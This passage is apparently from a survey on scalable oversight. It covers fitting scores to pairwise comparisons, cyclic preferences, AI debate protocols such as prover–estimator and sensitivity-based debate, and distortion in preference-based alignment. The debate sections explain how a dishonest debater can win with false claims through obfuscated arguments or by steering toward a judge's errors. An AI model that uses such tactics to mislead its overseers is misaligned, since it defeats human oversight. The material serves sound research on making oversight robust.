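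Reducing the noise in comparisons doesn't always help. If σo becomes very small while the gaps stay the same, nearly every pair has a win rate close to 0 or 100 percent, so the overseer's comparisons give an excellent ranking but hardly any information about distances. κ then approaches zero and the upper bound grows without limit.

### Which pairs to compare

If two groups of items are never compared with each other, adding a constant to every score in one group doesn't change the predicted win rate for any pair that was compared. The comparisons therefore have to link all the items, at least indirectly. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues shows that the choice of which pairs to compare strongly affects how accurately the scores can be estimated.

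Comparing all pairs equally often gives a total squared error proportional to d²/n, which is the best possible rate. Comparing every item with a single central item achieves the same rate, so an overseer can use one standard answer and needs 99 different pairs for 100 items instead of 4,950. If each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as d³/n, because the estimated gap between the two ends adds up the errors of all the links.

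Noisy comparisons give a poor estimate of the relative strength of two groups when only one pair links them. Suppose 100 items form two groups of 50, and the overseer compares all pairs within each group but only one pair across them. If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over these pairs, only about four fall on the linking pair, and the estimate of how the groups relate depends entirely on those four.

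Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this to reward models, which learn from features of the responses. They identify two conditions for accurate ranking: large gaps between true scores, and training comparisons that are well connected to the comparisons the model will make later. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

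The models trained on two safety-focused datasets reached 74 and 75 percent accuracy. The model trained on SHP, which has smaller gaps but much better connectivity to the test questions, reached 78 percent, and the one trained on UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82 percent. These results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of gaps, connectivity and subject matter.

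### When the fitted gaps mislead

Win rates measure strength only if the overseer's errors depend on the gap in the way the model assumes. Preference datasets rarely allow a direct check. Whitfill and Slocum point out that these datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, and a single comparison doesn't show whether the preferred response would win 55 or 99 times out of 100. A reward model has to infer this from similar pairs, so its estimate of the gap depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

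Even a precise win rate may be a poor measure of importance. A trivial improvement can win nearly every time, as in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example, and a vital one may win only narrowly. If one of two doses is fatal, a judge without medical training might still pick the safe one only 55 percent of the time, and the resulting gap of 0.2 is small because of the judge's ignorance.

Disagreement between people can also look like noise. If 73 percent of labelers firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, the pooled data give a gap of 1, just as they would if every labeler were mildly unsure. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of labeler in such a mixture, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

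The assumed shape of the noise can also be wrong. Bradley–Terry assumes that the noise follows a logistic curve. Whitfill and Slocum found that the prices labelers put on improvements clustered more tightly than that, and they count this against the model. The evidence is indirect, because Bradley–Terry describes repeated judgements of the same pair, while their distribution pools thousands of different pairs.

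According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if some set of scores reproduces every win rate. This holds, for example, when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. It may not hold when people write the winning response by editing the losing one. When the condition fails, the usual training method finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on the choice of pairs to compare.

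More data doesn't remove the error that arises when the data don't fit the model. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 points when they didn't. But the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes no scores can fit even the direction of the preferences. Suppose an overseer ranks three answers on three qualities and prefers whichever answer is better on two of them:

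| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | C | A | B |
| Brevity | B | C | A |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The same cycle appears if three labelers each care about a different quality and decide by majority vote.

Suppose an overseer prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80 percent of the time. To match these preferences, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Someone who sees only the scores would conclude that the overseer has no preference.

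*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model that can represent cyclic preferences. The model assigns each response a list of numbers instead of one score, and uses the lists for two responses to compute how strongly one beats the other. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result, and a logistic function converts the result into a win rate.

In the simplest version, each response is a point on a plane. The strength of one response against another is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly on a circle around the centre form a cycle. If the circle's radius is about 1.27, each point beats the next 80 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which all the points lie on a line that does not pass through the centre.

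Two papers separate the part of a preference that scores can explain from the cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does this for training language models, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) draws on a branch of mathematics that can split any table of pairwise gaps this way.

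Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 1, but A and C are level. The gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A add up to 3, whereas they would add up to 0 if they were differences between scores. Subtracting an equal share of this excess, 1, from each gap leaves A ahead of both B and C by 1, with B and C level, which a single score for each option can represent. The amount subtracted is the cyclic part of the comparisons, and its size shows how much those scores leave out.

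A model that allows cycles predicts choices better where cycles exist, but it no longer places answers on a single scale where a few labels could mark a cut-off, and it may not identify a best answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes one approach to this problem, Nash learning from human feedback, to Munos and colleagues. It treats training as a game between two players and looks for a mix of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. In the three-answer cycle, that means giving each answer a third of the time.

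Such a mix may be reasonable when people want different things from an answer, but it is harder to defend when the overseer is judging which claim is most likely to be true. If claim A is more probable than B, and B more probable than C, then C can't be more probable than A. At least one comparison in such a cycle must therefore be wrong, and a model that reproduces the cycle includes that error.

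## What debate protocols require of the judge

Fitting scores to comparisons takes many judgements, and the overseer has to understand the items well enough to compare them. Debate is meant for claims that are too complicated for the overseer to understand that well. The debaters can break such a claim down until they reach a smaller one that the judge can settle. Along the way someone, not necessarily the judge, may have to rank items, give a yes-or-no verdict or provide a number.

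### Naming a winner

In the debate protocol Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge picks a winner, and developers train each debater to maximize its chance of winning. Once trained, a debater can answer questions without a debate.

Naming a winner is an ordinal judgement about the debaters, and the winner may not have given the best answer. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing", so the judge must weigh usefulness as well as truth. In their holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice instead switches to Hawaii, Bob should win even if Hawaii is better than Bali, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A verdict for Bob therefore shows only that Alaska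 wasn't the best destination.

In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debates between people on physics questions that have clear answers but confuse most people. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a worse one, and the judge named the winner. The judge therefore had to choose the better of two answers, and the better one was correct because the researchers had set up the debates that way. If both answers had been wrong, the judge would still have had to pick one. When the debaters disagreed about a supporting claim, they debated that claim instead, and the verdict on it decided the whole debate.

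### One bit from the judge

If a question has a yes-or-no answer, one debater can defend "yes" and the other "no", so the judge chooses an answer by choosing a winner. To work out which questions debate could settle, Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Without a debate, this judge can answer only questions it can solve alone. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a very large sudoku grid can be completed. If Bob may then reply, the answer is "yes" when Alice has a statement that none of Bob's replies can defeat. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply" to this condition.

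If the number of exchanges in a debate may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play by the debaters settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The judge of that debate only has to check that the moves are legal and compare the final scores, and does not have to evaluate how good any move is.

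The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE.

According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE without reading the whole debate. The number of queries the judge makes to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly fixed number of queries.

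### Flaws that neither debater can find

Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because Bob must know that Alice's claim is false and also find the part that is false. In 2020, Barnes described debates in which Bob can't find that part, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the obfuscation problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds a factor in a reasonable time. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but not which. If he picks an interval without a factor, Alice divides it up again, and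 everything she claims from then on is true. The judge correctly accepts her last small claim, so Alice wins even though her original claim is false, and a judge who was better at evaluating small claims wouldn't change this.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing. Alice has to write every step, even though the judge may need to check only one. For a large piece of software, for instance, she has to document how and why every part works.

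### Prover–estimator debate

In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to splitting claims but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
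2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the probability of each combination of true and false ones.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether one small claim is true.

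A computer settles the payoffs, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In each round, it draws true-or-false answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the parent claim. Suppose Bob gave that claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice called this too low. If the drawn answers make the claim true, she gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and if they make it false, she loses 0.3. Calling the probability too high reverses the signs of these payoffs, and "about right" earns nothing. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. Alice also gets a starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

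Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before it, where ρ is a number the developers choose in advance. With d layers of subclaims, the starting reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), and the payoffs are multiplied by 1/ρ^d in the first round and by 1 in the last.

Bob therefore supplies the numbers. Alice only has to know whether his numbers are too high or too low, and the judge only has to say whether a small claim is true.

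### Defeating a false claim without finding the flaw

In the prime-number example, suppose Alice splits the range into ten intervals and exactly one contains a factor, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0. He then reports that exactly one interval contains a factor, with each equally likely, so each interval has a 0.9 probability of containing no factor. Every random draw from this distribution has one interval with a factor, which agrees with his first answer.

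Alice can pick an interval and call 0.9 too low. If the judge can settle the matter at this point, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she averages zero. Calling 0.9 too high also averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

The protocol works only if Bob's probabilities are correct in size as well as order. If he reported the square of each probability, the subclaims would keep the same ranking, but 0.9 would become 0.81. Alice could then call 0.81 too low and gain 0.09 on average.

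### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob's freedom to be uncertain is a problem for honest provers, because he can also spread doubt across the subclaims of a true argument. Whether this works depends on how much the conclusion changes when the subclaims are slightly in doubt.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that most of five studies support a drug, and four of them do. There is one layer of subclaims and ρ is 2. If Bob is honest, Alice gets only her starting reward of 1/2² = 0.25. If Bob gives her claim a probability of 0, she loses the starting reward, but to stay consistent he has to report that at most two studies support the drug. The least conspicuous way is to report that two of the four supporting studies, chosen at random, don't support it, so he gives each of the four a probability of 0.5. Alice picks one and says this is too low, the judge confirms that the study supports the drug,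 and she gains 0.5, so Bob would have done better to be honest.

Now suppose that Alice's claim is a theorem and her subclaims are the five steps of a proof, all correct and necessary. Bob gives the theorem a probability of 0 and reports that one step, chosen at random, is wrong, which gives each step a probability of 0.8. When Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she gains only 0.2, less than the 0.25 she would get if Bob were honest, so Bob does better by denying a true claim.

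Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For the four supporting studies, ρ is 2, so a 10 percent chance of error in each study means at most a 20 percent chance of error in the conclusion. For the five-step proof, ρ is 5, so the same chance of error in each step can mean a 50 percent chance of error in the conclusion. In the paper's example, two thirds of the published studies support a drug. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 46 of 90 studies support the drug, a single flawed study is enough, so ρ is 46.

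Developers can admit less stable arguments by choosing a higher ρ, but this makes the rewards very small. With three layers of subclaims, the starting reward is 1/16 if ρ is 2 and less than one in four million if ρ is 46.

An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The definition now uses the marginal probability of each subclaim, the chance that it is true taken by itself, instead of the conditional probability, the chance that it is true given the answers to the others.

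The difference matters because Alice challenges one subclaim at a time, so she can gain only from errors in Bob's marginal probabilities. In the five-step proof, he gives each step only a 20 percent chance of being wrong, but his report implies that the fifth step is certainly wrong if the first four are right. A limit on the errors in his conditional probabilities would exclude this report, even though it lets him deny a true claim with little penalty.

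### Completeness and soundness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. The completeness part guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. This guarantee requires that she can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and that her decomposition is ρ-stable throughout.

Soundness limits the payoff of a dishonest Alice. For every strategy of hers, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small allowance for error. If 1/ρ^(d+1) is 0.25 and she answers 80 percent of questions correctly, her average payoff is at most about 0.20. Soundness doesn't require stability, because instability may make a correct argument lose but doesn't help Alice win with false answers.

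Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on the size of his strategy grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim, because he must give a probability for every combination of answers. This growth is manageable for five studies but infeasible for 90.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. In the proof, Bob starts by considering all combinations equally likely, and his probabilities are adjusted repeatedly until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Nobody could carry out these adjustments in practice, because each requires the correct answers. They also produce a Bob who matches one particular Alice, so the theorem assumes that she commits to a strategy first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained. To get probabilities from a language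 model, they suggest sampling its answer repeatedly or reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false".

The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions. On any single question, a false answer may still earn Alice a good payoff.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that handles the same class of problems without probabilities of truth. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. She loses at once if her marks don't yield her original answer under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "most of the studies". Her opponent, Bob, may then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim, and Alice has to defend her mark for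 it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether one small claim is true, and Alice wins if her mark for that claim matches the judge's decision.

Bob measures sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. He keeps the sum of the weights as low as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This lowest sum, called the fractional block sensitivity, is the smallest ρ for which the decomposition is ρ-stable. Bob objects if it exceeds a limit the developers chose. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

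If Alice marks four of the five studies as supporting the drug, Bob gives each of the four a weight of ½ and the fifth a weight of 0, for a sum of 2. If most of the studies don't support the drug, at least two of Alice's four marks are wrong, so Bob has at least an even chance of picking a wrong one. Li and colleagues contrast an argument that two thirds of the literature supports a claim, where Bob's chance is at least one in four, with an argument that 50 out of 99 papers support it. One bad paper would overturn the majority of 50, so each of those papers has a weight of 1, and Bob might have only one chance in 50 of finding the error. The weights sum to 50, so if the limit were 4, Bob would object instead of picking a paper.

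Nobody in this protocol states how likely anything is to be true. Bob calculates weights, but only from the voting rule and Alice's marks, so he doesn't have to know anything about the drug. In the 2018 debate, by contrast, he had to work out which of Alice's subclaims was false.

A single debate may easily miss a lie. If the sensitivity is 4 at each of three levels, Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 293 times raises that chance to 99 percent, whereas if each claim had 90 subclaims, checking every claim at the lowest level would take 729,000 checks. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim wins every repetition, provided the judge makes no mistakes.

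Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each individual question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to how Alice plays. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. In the three-level example, any method may need at least 52 answers from the judge to be right at least 90 percent of the time.

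Both protocols exclude some correct arguments. Li and colleagues defend this by saying people should distrust any argument that relies on many uncertain human judgements all being right. This defence is persuasive for evidence from studies but not for mathematics, where a long proof fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

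### Judges who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. The theorems therefore show that a debate can reach whatever conclusion the judge's own answers to small questions would support. If those answers are wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, even when both debaters play perfectly.

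Zhang and colleagues instead allow for mistakes. In their protocol, a person questions a single model and checks details of its argument one at a time. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted but a true one more likely to be rejected. Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least 20 percent of the time, but the person wrongly fails 2 percent of the checks on a true claim. A false claim then has at most about a 1 percent chance of passing all 20 checks in a 20-check session, but a true claim has only a 67 percent chance.

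The same problem affects repeated debates. If the judge in Li and colleagues' protocol got a random 1 percent of small claims wrong, an honest Alice would have about a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. Developers would have to look at how often she lost rather than whether she ever lost. An honest Alice would lose about 1 percent of the debates, and a dishonest one might lose as few as 2.5 percent. Systematic errors would be worse, because Alice chooses how to split the claim and could steer the debate towards questions the judge tends to get wrong.

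### Learning from verdicts

The debaters may also have to find out how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this as a sequence of yes-or-no questions. For each, the first debater proposes an answer, both debaters argue, and the judge rules on which answer the arguments support. The debaters don't know the judge's rule in advance and never see the correct answers, so they can learn only from the verdicts.

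The judge in this model always gives a yes-or-no verdict. Lechner and colleagues note that the verifier returns a score in some other work, including, by their count, prover–estimator debate. But the score in that protocol is the payoff, which the computer, rather than the human judge, calculates from Bob's probabilities and the judge's verdict.

A judge can assess the arguments correctly and still favour a false answer. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the same question recurs, and the first debater can choose between two arguments. One leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the second debater replies. With the other, weaker argument, the judge's answer depends on the reply. If the first debater uses the weaker argument for the wrong answer and the second debater's reply supports that answer, the judge accepts it. The first debater has won, so it has no reason to change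 its argument or answer and can repeat the mistake forever.

The second debater may behave this way if developers train it to minimize its losses in the worst case. Whatever strategy it uses, an opponent who always gives correct, well-argued answers would beat it every time, so by that standard all its strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses it could have avoided. In the example, this reduces the expected number of wrong answers from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total. It doesn't always help. In another example, debaters trained this way can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake.

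Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from a stream of examples. In ordinary learning, k wrong labels cause about k extra mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, if cooperating debaters would make up to d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. The debaters never see the correct answer, so they can't check a verdict against it.

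### Debates and truth comparison games

The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are similar in structure to truth comparison games, though neither group draws the connection. In each, a player defends a complex claim, the players replace it with simpler ones, and one small check decides the result. In the PSPACE result, "there is a statement" corresponds to the moves for "or", where the proponent typically chooses, and "for every reply" corresponds to the moves for "and", where the opponent typically does.

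| Protocol | First player | Second player | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2018 | answer and arguments | answer and arguments | winner |
| Prover–estimator debate | subclaims, and "too low" or "too high" | probabilities | true or false |
| Sensitivity-based debate | subclaims marked true or false | objection or random pick | true or false |
| Truth comparison game | choice of what to defend | choice of what to attack | order of two atoms |

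Truth comparison games and the prime-number debate require different abilities from the players. In a truth comparison game, anyone who knows how the atoms rank can rank all the parts of the formula by working through it once, so an opponent can always find the branch that defeats a false claim. Bob has no such method in the prime-number debate, because knowing the rules of arithmetic isn't enough to find the factor.

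The truth comparison game also allows arguments from long conjunctions, which sensitivity-based debate can rule out. Suppose the proponent claims that C is at most as true as a conjunction of 90 atoms, and exactly one atom is less true than C. In the truth comparison game, the opponent wins by picking that atom. In sensitivity-based debate with a limit of 4, Alice couldn't use such an argument even if all 90 parts held, because an error in any one of them would overturn it.

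The debate theorems require the judge to give a yes-or-no answer to the last small question, which may itself be a comparison, such as whether one study is more reliable than another. A judge who can only compare could therefore take part in any of these debates if the debaters can reduce the original claim to comparisons. They might be able to do this for the claim that one design is safer than another. For the claim that a design is safe enough, at least one comparison would have to involve a fixed standard, just as testing whether a formula is fully true requires comparing it with ⊤. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator, Bob, would still have to give probabilities for how the judge's comparisons will turn out.

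## Choosing between models when answers improve in different places

A debate settles one claim, but a developer training a language model has to choose between whole models, each of which answers many prompts. A change that improves some answers often makes others worse. In a training run by Whitfill and Slocum, the training objective improved on average but ended up worse than at the start for 27 percent of the held-out examples they tracked. To decide whether such a change is worthwhile, the developer has to weigh the gains against the losses.

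### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the better model if it only receives comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 answers prompt 1 better, and model 2 answers prompt 2 better. Two developers could agree on this but care about the prompts to different degrees.

| | Model 1's lead on prompt 1 | Model 2's lead on prompt 2 | Preferred model |
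|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

The developers give identical answers whenever they compare two responses to the same prompt. An algorithm that uses only those comparisons gets the same data from both developers, however many comparisons it collects, so it picks the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

The same happens in the earlier medical example. If the medical correction were worth 0.3 instead of 100, every comparison would have the same result, but the model with two improvements of 0.2 each would be better.

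The theorem depends on a trade-off between models, because if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would identify it. The theorem also assumes error-free comparisons, so it does not settle whether developers could use the Bradley–Terry model to infer the size of each improvement from noisy choices. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that they could, for the reasons given earlier. The theorem shows that the algorithm must sometimes be wrong, but not how often or by how much.

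### Comparisons that span prompts

The overseer may be able to get around the theorem without stating numbers. If someone asked the two developers which whole model they preferred, they would give different answers, and those answers are ordinal judgements. However, Whitfill and Slocum suggest that in practice a labeler might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots.

Choices between lotteries can also help, but only if the lotteries involve more than one prompt. When an overseer ranks lotteries over answers to a single prompt, the choices place those answers on an interval scale with its own zero and unit. The separate zeros don't affect comparisons between models, because every model has to answer every prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt raises every model's total equally. The separate units do affect them, because nothing relates a unit on the medical prompt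 to a unit on the other prompts. In the proof, the two developers agree even about lotteries, as long as each lottery concerns one prompt.

A choice involving both prompts does relate the units. The first developer in the table would be indifferent between a 10 percent chance of the improvement on prompt 1 and getting the improvement on prompt 2 for certain, so the improvement on prompt 1 is worth ten times as much to that developer.

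An overseer can also judge which improvement is larger. That is enough to choose between the two models in the table, but not always when there are more prompts. In both versions of the medical example, the correction is worth more than either small improvement. Whether it is worth more than both together depends on their sizes, much as the verdict in Łukasiewicz logic can depend on sums of degrees.

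### When voters care to different degrees

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, has a similar problem with voters in place of prompts. A ballot that ranks the options doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one to another. In 2006 Procaccia and Rosenschein defined distortion to measure the resulting loss. It is the worst-case ratio between the total value of the best option and the total value of the option that a voting rule picks using only rankings.

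*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) gives the example of an electorate in which half the voters prefer A to B and half prefer B to A. Suppose 50 voters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 50 value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A is worth 50 in total and B 5, but the rankings are tied. A rule that picks B gets a tenth of the value it would get from A. If B's supporters cared even less, the ratio of A's value to B's could be arbitrarily large.

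Researchers often rule out such cases by assuming that each voter's values add up to 1. In the worst case for the tied vote, A's supporters then value A at 1 and B at 0, while B's supporters value both at about 0.5. A is worth about 75 in total and B about 25, so picking B gives a ratio of about 3.

The loss can grow quickly with the number of options, m. Suppose the option with the most first places wins. It has at least 1/m of the first places, and each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least 1/m² of the highest total any option could have. With ten options, the ratio is at most 100. According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), no deterministic rule can improve on this rate of growth. Randomised rules can reduce it to the order of √m. If voters and options are points in space and each voter wants an option close by, the best ratio a deterministic rule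 can guarantee is 3, however many options there are.

### The loss when people train a model

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion for people who compare a model's answers. Each person has their own values for the answers, between 0 and 1, and compares them according to a Bradley–Terry model. The number β determines how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

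(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited data.

| β | Chance that someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because they show less about how much people care. With β at 5, a gap of 1 raises the win rate by 49.3 points, from 50 to 99.3 percent. A gap of 0.01 raises it by about 1.25 points, which is 2.53 times as much per unit of gap. Many people with weak preferences can therefore outvote a few people with strong ones.

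For example, suppose about 20 percent of people value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 5, A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, because each person values those answers equally. Every pair is therefore tied, and no method can tell from the comparisons which answer is A. But A has an average value of 0.2 and the others 0.08, so a method that misses A gets only 40 percent of the value it could have.

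If each person repeated every comparison many times, a developer could estimate each person's values separately and see that A's supporters care ten times as much. One comparison from each of a million people doesn't provide that information.

Nash learning from human feedback, the game-based method described earlier, always reaches the lower bound on distortion. The usual method, which fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons, has about twice that distortion or more when β is large.

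The loss can be far greater if training also keeps the new model close to the original one, as it usually does. Suppose β is 10. One person in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. B beats C in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, and A beats C in about 2.2. If nearly all the data come from comparisons with C, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A. If the original model also almost never gives answer C, the new model can only shift between A and B. Training then moves it towards B, although A is worth 500 times as much on average.

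This example requires comparisons involving C to outnumber direct comparisons of A and B by more than 20,000 to one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the answers that people compare come from the original model.

Measured losses can be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person for training, then measured the result with other people's ratings. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best single choice for that group would have been worth 28 percent more to it. Their method, which can give different answers to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the model can give.

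### Prompts as voters

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that a similar loss can arise with a single overseer. It treats prompts as voters and a model's strategies for answering them as candidates. The following table adds numbers to one of the paper's examples, in which the model can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them.

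| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best overall, but it comes second on every prompt. Strategy A beats each of the others on two of the three prompts, so training on comparisons favours A. If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt instead of 0.9, the comparisons would be the same, but A would be the best choice.

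Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any pretrained model, whatever method developers use to train it on comparisons. For some set of values, the trained model is worse than the best one available by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are far more prompts than strategies or kinds of prompt the model can distinguish. If the model could tell the three prompts apart, comparisons would be enough to teach it to use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3.

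Noise in the comparisons doesn't always help. In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two values. If an answer worth 100 competes with one worth 50 on one prompt, and an answer worth 0.02 competes with one worth 0.01 on another, the better answer wins two times out of three on both, so the win rates don't show which prompt matters more. Zhao and colleagues find that the loss under this model can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

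Zhao and colleagues suspect that careful reasoning often resembles strategy C. A model that backtracks to check its steps avoids some errors, but it also gives longer answers to questions it would have got right anyway. The researchers selected two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeler, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This preference wasn't a mistake, since both answers were correct. But a model trained on such judgements would learn to backtrack less, even on questions where it needs to.

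### How far a few numbers help

In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) study voting rules that start with each voter's full ranking and then use a few questions to learn how much the voter values the options. The orders of growth in the table omit constant factors.

| Questions to each voter | Distortion with m options |
|---|---|
| None | m² |
| None, but the rule may choose at random | about √m |
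| Value of the favourite | at most m |
| Values of the top λ options | at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ |
| About log m values | √m |
| About (log m)² values | a constant |

The two results that don't use value questions assume that each voter's values add up to 1, but the results that use them don't. With 100 options, asking each voter for the value of their favourite limits the distortion to 100, and asking about their top ten options limits it to 10.9.

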